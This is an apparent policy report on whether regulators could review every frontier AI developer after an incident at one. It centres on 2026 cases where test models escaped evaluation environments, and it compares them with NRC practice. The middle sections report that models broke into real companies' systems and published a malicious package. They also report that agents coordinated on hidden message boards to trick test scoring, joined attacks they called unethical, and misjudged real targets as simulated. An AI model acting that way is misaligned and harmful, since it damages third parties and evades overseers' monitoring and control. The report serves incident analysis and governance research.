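# Industry-wide license review of frontier AI developers after an incident at one of them

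## What an industry-wide license review would be, and what powers exist today

In an industry-wide license review, a regulator responds to an incident at one licensed company by examining every licensed company that may have the same fault. Nuclear and aviation regulators work this way. If a pump fails at one power plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can ask every operator with the same pump to check it and answer in writing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order the owners of all aircraft of one design to look for a crack that was found in one of them. The United States does not license the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so there are no licenses to review, though several bills before Congress would introduce licensing.

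Suppose a company's AI model escapes the computers its testers confined it to and breaks into another firm's servers, as models from several developers did in 2026. The company tells the authorities and repairs its test setup. Its competitors know of no such incident of their own. Should they have to show that they do not have the same fault?

A license here means a regulator's permission for a company, the licensee, to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The regulator can attach conditions to the license and can suspend or revoke it. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, though opinions differ on how near. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July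 2026, instead uses a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training.

An incident is a failure of an AI system or its safeguards that caused harm or could have. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does, or cutting its test environment off from the internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. One company's incident might concern another, most clearly when the other company relies on a safety case. If developer B's safety case depends on a certain kind of isolation working, and that isolation has just failed at developer A, B can no longer rely on that premise, even though nothing at B has changed.

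### Reporting, enforcement and review

Three different things can follow from the incident at A. One is a report, in which A tells a government office what happened. California already requires this within 15 days of discovery, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. A federal bill would require it within seven days, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

Enforcement may come next. The regulator fines A, or orders it to withdraw the model, because A broke a rule or the model is dangerous.

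After an incident at developer A, an industry-wide review concerns developers B, C and D. The regulator has no evidence that they broke any rule, only evidence about A and some reason to think that the others resemble A in the relevant respect. A law can therefore have strict reporting duties and heavy fines and still give nobody the authority to question B. A review can also consist only of questions, and find that B solved the problem years ago.

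### Where the idea comes from

The idea that an AI incident might recur at other companies goes back at least to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). The paper advises developers on what to do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, with responses ranging from blocking individual users to shutting the model down. The last stage it describes, the follow-up, covers repairs and lessons learned. The paper adds there, in a parenthesis, that outside parties might need to play a large part when an incident is particularly severe and likely to occur in other companies' models.

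O'Brien and colleagues also noted that a company that pulls a model from the market out of caution may fall behind less careful competitors, which is partly why they wanted industry-wide collaboration. This is a decent argument for reviewing everyone, since a developer has less to lose by admitting a fault if its rivals must then look for the same fault. The proposals from O'Brien and colleagues covered only models that the developer serves through an interface it controls. Once a company has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it cannot take them back, and neither could a regulator conducting a review.

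*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four areas, one of which is domestic safety regulation. It also surveys critics of the analogy, who object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that it develops fast and unpredictably. The first two objections have most force against comparisons with weapons and treaties. They matter less for power plant licensing, where a regulator oversees a known company running a civilian product. The objection about speed also applies to licensing, because an NRC-style review assumes that the pump will still be in the plant when the answers come in, whereas a developer may have replaced its model by then.

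Developers have also drawn on aviation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an FAA-style testing regime under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contrasts this with a blueprint OpenAI had published eight days earlier, which would require a federal evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator stop the release. A developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, cites cars, medicines and nuclear energy to argue for mandatory vetting. These proposals mainly borrow the check before launch from older industries. An industry-wide review would borrow their follow-up after something has gone wrong, and the more useful precedent for that is the government's power to reverse a deployment under Anthropic's proposal.

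Brundage and colleagues want private audits of frontier developers to combine periodic deep assessments with reviews triggered by particular events, including serious incidents. They say an auditor's conclusion should lapse when its key assumptions no longer hold. They do not limit this to assumptions that fail at the audited company, so the principle would seem to cover developer B's failed assumption too.

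### The law in December 2026

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to hold a license or pass a safety review before it releases a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework, which left AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes. Members of Congress have since introduced more bills, but none has become law.

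The state laws mostly require transparency, as California's and New York's do for the largest models. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies independent third-party audits as the main distinguishing feature of SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in response. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that an early federal draft resembles these laws in a central duty, which is that large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

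Federal vetting is voluntary. Developers may submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, and may stop at any time. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. The executive branch has also improvised. In June it used export controls against one developer's model, although Sexton points out that a rival's model had similar capabilities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

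The bills range from letting the government inspect models to letting it refuse approval. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is near the mild end. It would require a company to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and to enter the model in a public registry. The bill doesn't require approval, but its penalty of at least $100,000 a day oddly depends on whether the company has obtained security guidance that the bill elsewhere treats as voluntary. The registry may be the most useful part for an industry-wide review, because it would give a regulator a list of companies to contact.

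In September, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. The power to request proof resembles the NRC's written questions in form, and as reported it could be used even if the developer had not had an incident. But Reuters' sources were a Senate aide and a lobbyist, and the text was still under negotiation, so the final wording could easily be narrower.

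By early December, lawmakers had proposed three more ambitious bills, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also introduce licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to federal safety standards, but Hashim and colleagues warn that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. They consider a revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

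Another bill would license AI development itself. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for "advanced" AI and have complete access to permit holders' digital and physical infrastructure (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

If the government licenses each release with a single decision, a regulator that later learns of a fault at A needs a separate power to reopen the approvals it gave to B and C. When the government licenses the work itself, each company must hold a permit to keep working, which the regulator can review at any time.

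### Could these powers reach a developer that had no incident?

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, was still pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Its July text would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private auditors that the very largest developers would have to retain, but not the developers themselves. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts.

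Most of its incident provisions apply only to the company concerned. A developer must report incidents in its own models within 72 hours. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce must name a developer and a model and find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A preliminary determination is enough for an order of up to 45 days. By default, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which may have inherited its fault. If B's weakness has some other source, the Secretary would have to make a separate case against B's model.

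Section 5(h) is worded more loosely. It would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, require a very large frontier developer to obtain an extra assessment at any time if this is necessary to monitor significant changes in risk, "including after a critical safety incident." The clause doesn't specify whose incident, whereas the reporting duty applies to an incident "with respect to a frontier model of such developer." The absence of similar words in section 5(h) is an argument for reading it broadly, as a power to send auditors into one developer because of an incident at another.

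The clause can also be read more narrowly, because finding a flaw that B has had all along arguably reveals a risk rather than changing it. The clause pairs incidents with substantial modifications to a developer's model, system or operations, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of one company at a time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention the power, so the sponsors probably did not see it as a way to review an industry. The broad reading seems to fit the text slightly better, but a developer's lawyers would have plenty of grounds to contest it. On either reading, the clause covers only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which leaves out a smaller company with an equally capable model.

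The FRONTIER Act also contains a less obvious route to reviewing other developers after an incident. An IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days if it determines, in light of new information, that its earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds. An accident at a competitor is new information, but the IVO would have to hear about it. The bill restricts incident reports to officials with a specific need to know, and no provision directs the Under Secretary to warn other developers or their IVOs. Congress would receive anonymized and aggregated information once a year.

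The other July bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Once the Department of Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order "the covered entity at issue" to cut off users or shut its system down, which confines the order to the company that had the incident. The department's power to subpoena testimony and documents has no such limit, so it could presumably question B about a fault found at A, as long as the questions served the act's purposes. Beyond that, it could not order B to do anything until B had an incident of its own. The definition of a covered incident also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. This exclusion is awkward because the bill's sponsor, in an interview posted by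 the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), urged its passage because of break-ins by AI agents, the first of which began in a test.

Together, the two July texts would give officials some grounds to question a developer that had no incident, but much weaker grounds to make it change anything.

### Four questions

A regime designed for industry-wide reviews would have to define which incidents are serious enough, and likely enough to recur at other developers, to start one. Defining them is hard. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

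An industry-wide review would have to define which developers count as similar to the one at fault. Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs, so a regulator could write to all of them, but a fault from a shared supplier or dataset may also affect companies well outside that group.

The law also has to determine who must prove that B has A's weakness, or that it does not, and what access to B's models and records comes with that burden.

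The last question is what remedy a regulator may demand of a company that has broken no rule, and what the company must show to have the demand lifted. Demands could range from a written answer to the suspension of a model.

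## The 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. Something like an industry-wide review followed, though no regulator ordered it. An incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and its findings prompted a supplier the two companies shared to alert other customers.

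The tests were mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Developers use them to find out how dangerous a model could be, so they switch off some of the released product's safeguards. The exercises run in an evaluation environment, a set of computers that usually has no connection to the internet.

### How one disclosure led to the next

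On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI told it whose models were responsible. The day before OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

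OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, traces the trouble to May, when an agent (a running copy of a model, working on a task) left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages to the test machines. By late May agents were also using the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed both kinds of activity. The people who dealt with an outage of the server in early July did not recognize the significance of this activity. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by July 8 and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19.

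On July 23, Anthropic began a look-back, a search of past records for cases that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have had internet access. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organizations. All three came from tests built by Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

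Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during one of its tests, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4. Within eight days, OpenAI's earlier disclosure had prompted a search at a competitor that helped uncover a second OpenAI incident.

The same week, Meta confirmed that a mistake by its evaluator had given the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* adds that Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the company's internal environment.

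On September 18 Google became the last of the four companies to acknowledge an incident, confirming a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, again during tests by Irregular. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had guessed credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered.

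Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had an incident of its own. In an exercise that began on July 25, it counted 19 unauthorized actions by models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two and Anthropic's models for the rest. In one, Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. In the episode ComplexDiscovery considers most serious, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

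### One issue or several?

The Hugging Face, Irregular and UK incidents had different technical causes. OpenAI had closed off its test machines except for access to the package server, and its models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that server's software. Irregular left an internet connection open by mistake, while the models were told in the test instructions that there was none. The UK institute deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could fetch tools as a real attacker would. It named the networks they were allowed to attack and some systems they were not, but did not explicitly tell them how they could use the internet.

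A regulator following up on each incident would need a different list of companies and different questions. For the software flaw, it would look for everyone running the same package server. For the open connection, it would get Irregular's customer list. For the British case, it would ask whether other testers had made the same decision about instructions, since there is no broken component to look for.

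ComplexDiscovery also describes a case involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. During a test, the model looked up the answers on GitHub, which the testers had left reachable so that the environment could install software. The model didn't break into anything, but its score was worthless.

Irregular has argued that the disclosures involving its own tests are one event. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single scenario, in which a model plays a malicious employee trying to get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company, but it matched a real, little-known domain, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real site. According to Irregular, every disclosure after Anthropic's on July 30 concerned the same issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular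 said the same of Google's case in September.

OpenAI's account supports this, since it describes the same coincidence of names, but Anthropic's incidents mostly do not. The coincidence explains the four runs by Claude Opus 4.7, which failed to find the flag at its assigned target, came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it. Claude Mythos 5, working on a different scenario, published a malicious software package in a public registry. A security company's automatic scanner picked up the package and ran it, and the model used the credentials it obtained to get into that company's systems. An unreleased research model was working on yet another scenario when the environment automatically shut down its target. The model looked for a substitute, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into an unrelated company's application. A badly chosen name played no part in the last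 two cases, which share only the supplier and the open connection with the first.

Irregular's post leaves some room for this, because although it mainly discusses the name, it also attributes most of the problems it found to controls on internet access. Google's case also fits the narrow version poorly, because Google's models entered three companies' systems, while Irregular's description of the scenario mentions one real domain and one other site with a similar name. The claim of a single issue is much more plausible if the issue is the open connection.

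The choice between these readings matters for a review, because a regulator who accepted that everything came from one scenario might have been satisfied once Irregular withdrew it. But in September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was working on a different challenge from the same supplier and got out by the same route as the research model had.

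### Was it the test or the model?

Irregular also doubts that the name-coincidence incident reveals anything notable about a particular model. The real site lacked common protections, so most frontier models could easily have broken into it. Such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs, about 1 in 23,500, are consistent with that rate. Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models act as their developers intend). Its models had been told to attack something and misinformed about where they were.

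But even Anthropic's July account contained evidence that the models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognized at some point in each of its four runs that the company was real, and kept going. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

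Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with progress from one model generation to the next, but cautioned that these were three isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The caution was justified, because when Anthropic later replayed the research model's run from the point where the model had recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

By September Anthropic had also revised its operational explanation of the incidents. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, they classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly labeled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the incidents as involving biased reasoning and recklessness as well as a badly configured test. It regrets relying on what Claude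 wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The revision is more credible because a company has little to gain from changing its account in this direction.

The most relevant test of Irregular's view is Anthropic's replay of the Opus 4.7 incident, because that is the scenario with the matching name. When replayed from the point where the real site turned up, Opus 4.7 held back on its next step in about 17% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in about 82%. The figures are rough because Mythos 5.1 was continuing a run that another model had begun, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scenario reveals nothing about particular models. Irregular's argument is mostly about how easy the site was to break into, and less about whether a model should have tried.

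Opus 4.7 generally assumed that it had permission to attack the real company. It acted against the site in about 69% of replays, but this fell to 23% when Anthropic's researchers edited the replays so that the site displayed a notice forbidding access.

The evidence about model behavior is even stronger for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They recognized that it was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to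 help the group trick the test's scoring system. A misleading description of the network doesn't explain that choice. These findings cover only the Hugging Face incident, so they cannot settle what happened in Irregular's tests.

The investigation also had limits, some of which OpenAI set. The investigators had six days on site and an agreed list of seven questions, covering June 26 to July 13. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, it redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They could not query the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. There was also far too much material for them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to analyze it.

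OpenAI's own report attributes the incident to both the models and the test setup. It describes agents that cheated on tasks, refused to give up and adopted one another's goals, and tests that were not covered by the monitoring OpenAI already used elsewhere. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

At both companies, models that could neither finish their task nor quit looked for another way to succeed. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. At Anthropic, the research model had lost its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times before the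 session ended. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to quit, the model quit every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Being unable to finish or quit is a separate factor from how the models reached the internet, so a review that asked other developers only about OpenAI's package server would have missed it.

### What a compulsory review could have changed

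An industry-wide license review after OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 probably would not have prevented much. Where the dates are public, the break-ins during Irregular's tests were over before the disclosure. The exception is the British institute's exercise, which included Mythos 5 and began on July 25, two days after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations. An urgent notice to everyone running such tests might have made the institute reconsider its instructions. But the institute is a foreign government body with no license to review, so it would have received the notice only if the regulator had written to testers as well as developers.

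A review could have made more difference to how quickly everyone else found out.

| Incident | How the developer learned of it | Its public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Own security alert, July 19 | July 21 | 2 days |
| Anthropic, first three Irregular incidents | Own look-back, July 24 | July 30 | 6 days |
| OpenAI, Irregular | Notice from Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | 6 days |
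| OpenAI, UK institute | Notice from the institute, August 3 | August 4 | 1 day |
| Meta, Irregular | Notice from Irregular, late July | Early August | About a week |
| Google, Irregular | Notice from Irregular, late July | September 18 | About 7 weeks |

The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept quiet "for months", which is right only if Google knew before Irregular's notice. Counted from that notice, the delay was seven weeks, still much longer than the others took. Irregular said it had timed its own account to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but the account was online by mid-August, a month before Google confirmed anything. If a regulator had set a deadline, Irregular would not have had to choose between informing the public and protecting a customer, whether or not the events met any legal threshold for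 reporting.

Anthropic published within a week but got an important part of the explanation wrong, an error it attributes partly to its wish to disclose quickly. OpenAI released its findings in pieces and took five weeks to publish a full report, under what Fortune (2026) described as significant pressure from security researchers and executives. A sensible deadline would require developers to disclose the basic facts early and allow them to explain the incident later.

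The bigger gap is that not all developers are known to have searched for such incidents. Anthropic publicly urged other developers to run similar searches. OpenAI was already reviewing its models' wider activity, and by July 28 it had found a small number of cases in which they had used exposed credentials to access accounts on other services. That review evidently had not found the Irregular incident, since OpenAI says it learned of it from Irregular's notice on July 29. It is unclear whether Meta, Google or developers that have never disclosed an incident searched their own records for further cases.

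It is therefore hard to know what to conclude when a developer has disclosed no incidents. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI labs with no disclosed security lapse. In August, that record could have looked like evidence of better practice. A regulator that required a written answer from every developer could at least have distinguished those that had searched and found nothing from those that had not searched, although how much a clean search proves depends on how good the search was.

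Anthropic missed its fourth incident in its first look-back. It relied on AI agents to decide which runs to examine, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the set in August while assembling records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic was willing to investigate and had every reason to be thorough, but it found the missed incident because an outsider was about to look at its records. This is probably the best argument in the episode for making such reviews compulsory and having someone other than the developer check them.

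Asking the same questions at each developer would also have helped. METR's inquiry at OpenAI did not cover whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern or how it had arisen in training. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it more access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to interviews in which employees may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to remove parts of the data and see whether the behavior changes. Each developer currently negotiates how much an outside investigator may examine, so the results will be difficult to compare even when the same organization investigates.

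The fixes are just as scattered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets conditions for outside testers who use its models with reduced safeguards. They should verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet. OpenAI promised to review its own arrangements with testers, and Irregular is writing a white paper. For now, a supplier could face different rules from each customer, though these efforts may well converge.

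In the last week of July, a regulator could have asked every developer the same few questions: which outside firms test its models with safeguards off, who checks the isolation, whether any run has reached a real system, whether the model could have completed its task or quit, and what it did once the evidence suggested that its target was real. Anthropic has since answered most of these in public, and OpenAI has answered many of them for Hugging Face. Meta has not released a full incident report. Google has said that its model mistook the websites for part of the test, an explanation that Anthropic also gave in July and later found inadequate.

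## How the US nuclear regulator questions every plant after an event at one

When the NRC questions every plant that might share a fault, it can require answers under oath within weeks. The procedure takes few resources and is fast once the agency decides to use it, but the NRC learns only what operators tell it in response to the questions it thinks to ask. In 2001 it asked the operators of 69 reactors about cracks, and one of those reactors turned out to have a pineapple-sized hole in its lid.

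### From an event report to a letter

The process starts with reports the NRC already receives. Plants must notify the agency of significant events and follow up in writing, and suppliers must report defects in safety equipment. *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019), an NRC staff manual, also includes as sources inspectors' findings, foreign events, documents from the industry's own safety institute, and accidents in aviation or the chemical industry that reactor operators could learn from.

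A team called the clearinghouse meets regularly to screen the reports. If reports seem neither important for safety nor relevant to other plants, the team only emails them to the appropriate specialists. The others may get a full evaluation. An event qualifies for one if it carried at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. The team can also use its judgment, for instance when a failure is unfamiliar or fits a pattern of similar ones. If the cause is still unknown, staff keep the report open and screen it again once the plant's root-cause analysis arrives. The NRC aims to screen and distribute more than 90% of reports within 10 days and all of them within 30.

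One staff member then works out how far the problem might extend to other plants and recommends a response, which a branch chief accepts or rejects. The NRC may change its inspections, brief its staff, or write to the plants, for which it has four main types of document.

| Document | Typical use | Public comment first? | Must plants answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Recent events that operators should know about | No | No |
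| Regulatory issue summary | NRC positions, or approval of a solution the industry developed | Sometimes | No, any reply is voluntary |
| Generic letter | Technical problems that are not urgent | Normally, for at least 30 days | Usually |
| Bulletin | Significant and urgent problems | No | Yes |

When the NRC issues an information notice, it expects operators to check whether the event could happen at their plant and to consider steps to address it, but they need not report their conclusions to the agency.

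Under an NRC directive (2009), senior managers approve the idea for a bulletin, staff draft the text and lawyers check it. An internal committee looks for demands that the agency has not justified, and a separate committee of reactor safety experts can ask for a briefing. In an emergency, both committees can do their work after the bulletin is issued. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005) gives an example from radiotherapy. In December 1992, the NRC issued a bulletin one day after it heard of a second case in which a radioactive source had separated from its equipment. A cancer patient had died 17 days before the bulletin, at least partly from a radiation overdose.

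Staff then evaluate each reply, send inspectors where they think it necessary, and record which plants have finished. They must explain their conclusions in enough detail for the public to judge them. When they close a bulletin or generic letter, they must also assess whether its questions were the right ones and whether the answers were good enough to support a decision.

### The duty to answer under oath

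The NRC's power to require a reply to a bulletin comes from 10 CFR 50.54(f), a condition in every reactor license. Travers (1999), then the NRC's most senior staff official, quotes it in *Revisions to Generic Communication Program*. When the Commission asks, the licensee must submit written statements, signed under oath or affirmation, so that the Commission can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license. A reply to a bulletin is therefore literally evidence in a license review, even if the NRC has no complaint against the plant that sends it. A separate rule requires the information to be complete and accurate.

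The NRC has to show that the possible danger justifies the work of answering its questions. It estimated that each response to the 2001 bulletin on cracks would take 140 hours.

The duty is limited. In that bulletin, the NRC required operators to state within 30 days whether they would supply the requested information and whether it would be on time. An operator that declined had to propose an alternative and defend it. The NRC can use a bulletin or generic letter to request repairs or other action, but it needs a rule or an order to require them.

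Operators have sometimes felt bound by NRC requests that were not legal requirements. In 1998, a Senate committee complained that the NRC was bypassing the legal process for imposing requirements, partly through documents "that reactor operators feel obligated to follow." The staff now treat any requested action as potentially subject to the backfit rule, which limits new demands on existing plants. The industry also objected that the NRC cited 50.54(f) so often that ordinary questions looked urgent. Travers agreed to leave the clause out of most generic letters unless the agency could not get the information another way, but bulletins continued to rely on the clause.

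The rules may be changing, because an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due in November 2026. The wording that Travers quoted long predates that order. The system for reporting defects was still in place at the end of 2025, when the agency updated its *Procedures for Handling Deficiency Reports* (2025) under the existing regulations. Anyone who wanted to copy 50.54(f) into an AI statute would need to start from the revised text.

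The clause requiring plants to answer NRC's questions would be fairly easy to copy if Congress licensed frontier developers. NRC's *§ 39.17 Request for written statements* also puts the same condition into licenses for using radioactive sources in well logging. Without a license, Congress would have to create the duty to answer separately and decide the penalty for not answering.

### Cracks at Oconee

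In a pressurized-water reactor, the control rods pass through dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had known since the late 1980s that nozzles made of a nickel alloy could crack. It did not consider this urgent, because the cracks ran lengthwise along the tube and the NRC expected them to leak noticeably long before anything broke. A crack that runs around the tube is much more dangerous, because the nozzle could snap off and shoot out of the lid, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

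In February 2001, workers at Oconee 3 in South Carolina found small deposits of boric acid, less than a cubic inch, where nine of the nozzles left the lid. Operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the reaction, so a deposit can mean a leak. While repairing the nozzles, the workers found that two had cracks reaching almost halfway around. According to the NRC's later bulletin (2001), ultrasonic tests had already picked up signs of both cracks, but the owner, Duke Energy, had taken them for harmless surface cracking.

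The discovery showed that the cracks could run around the tube and that a serious one might hardly leak, which removed both reasons for not worrying. The NRC alerted all operators of pressurized-water reactors on April 30 in *Information Notice 2001-05* (2001) and discussed the problem with the industry in public meetings in April and June. It sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the licensees of 69 reactors on August 3, more than five months after the discovery at Oconee 3. Anthropic, by comparison, began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

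The NRC used part of that time to work out which plants most resembled Oconee 3. This kind of cracking depends on time and heat, so an industry research group had supplied a ranking of reactors by how many more years at full power each would need to match the time at temperature that Oconee 3 had reached when its cracks were found. The NRC then divided the reactors into four groups.

| Group | Distance from Oconee 3's condition | What the NRC suggested |
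|---|---|---|
| Already cracked | Not applicable | Test the metal of every nozzle, for example with ultrasound |
| High susceptibility | Less than 5 years | Look at every nozzle, after showing that a leak would be visible on this particular lid, or test the metal |
| Moderate susceptibility | 5 to 30 years | Look at every nozzle, with nothing blocking the view |
| Low susceptibility | More than 30 years | Nothing beyond the usual inspections |

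*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts five reactors in the first group and seven in the second, leaving 57 in the two lower groups.

The NRC wrote that the ranking model had large uncertainties, could not predict cracking, and was only a starting point. An earlier version had placed Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1 more than 15 years from reaching the condition of the most susceptible plant, but that reactor's nozzles had cracked anyway. The NRC sent the bulletin to the operators of all 69 reactors, and all of them had to describe their nozzles and recent inspections. The ranking determined only how much more they had to explain, so the NRC would still have had this basic information about a plant placed in the wrong group. This seems a sensible way to use an uncertain measure of similarity.

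Operators in the two upper groups had to describe their inspection plans. Those that did not intend to inspect before December 31, 2001, had to explain why their plants would comply with the regulations until they were inspected. *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001), issued in September, gave NRC inspectors instructions for checking what the plants were doing.

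### The hole at Davis-Besse

According to GAO, the operators of every highly susceptible reactor except Davis-Besse in Ohio and D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan planned to inspect by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown on March 31, 2002. On November 21, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft order that would have closed the plant by December 31. Eight days later, the head of the NRC's reactor office settled for a shutdown by February 16, with some extra precautions in the meantime.

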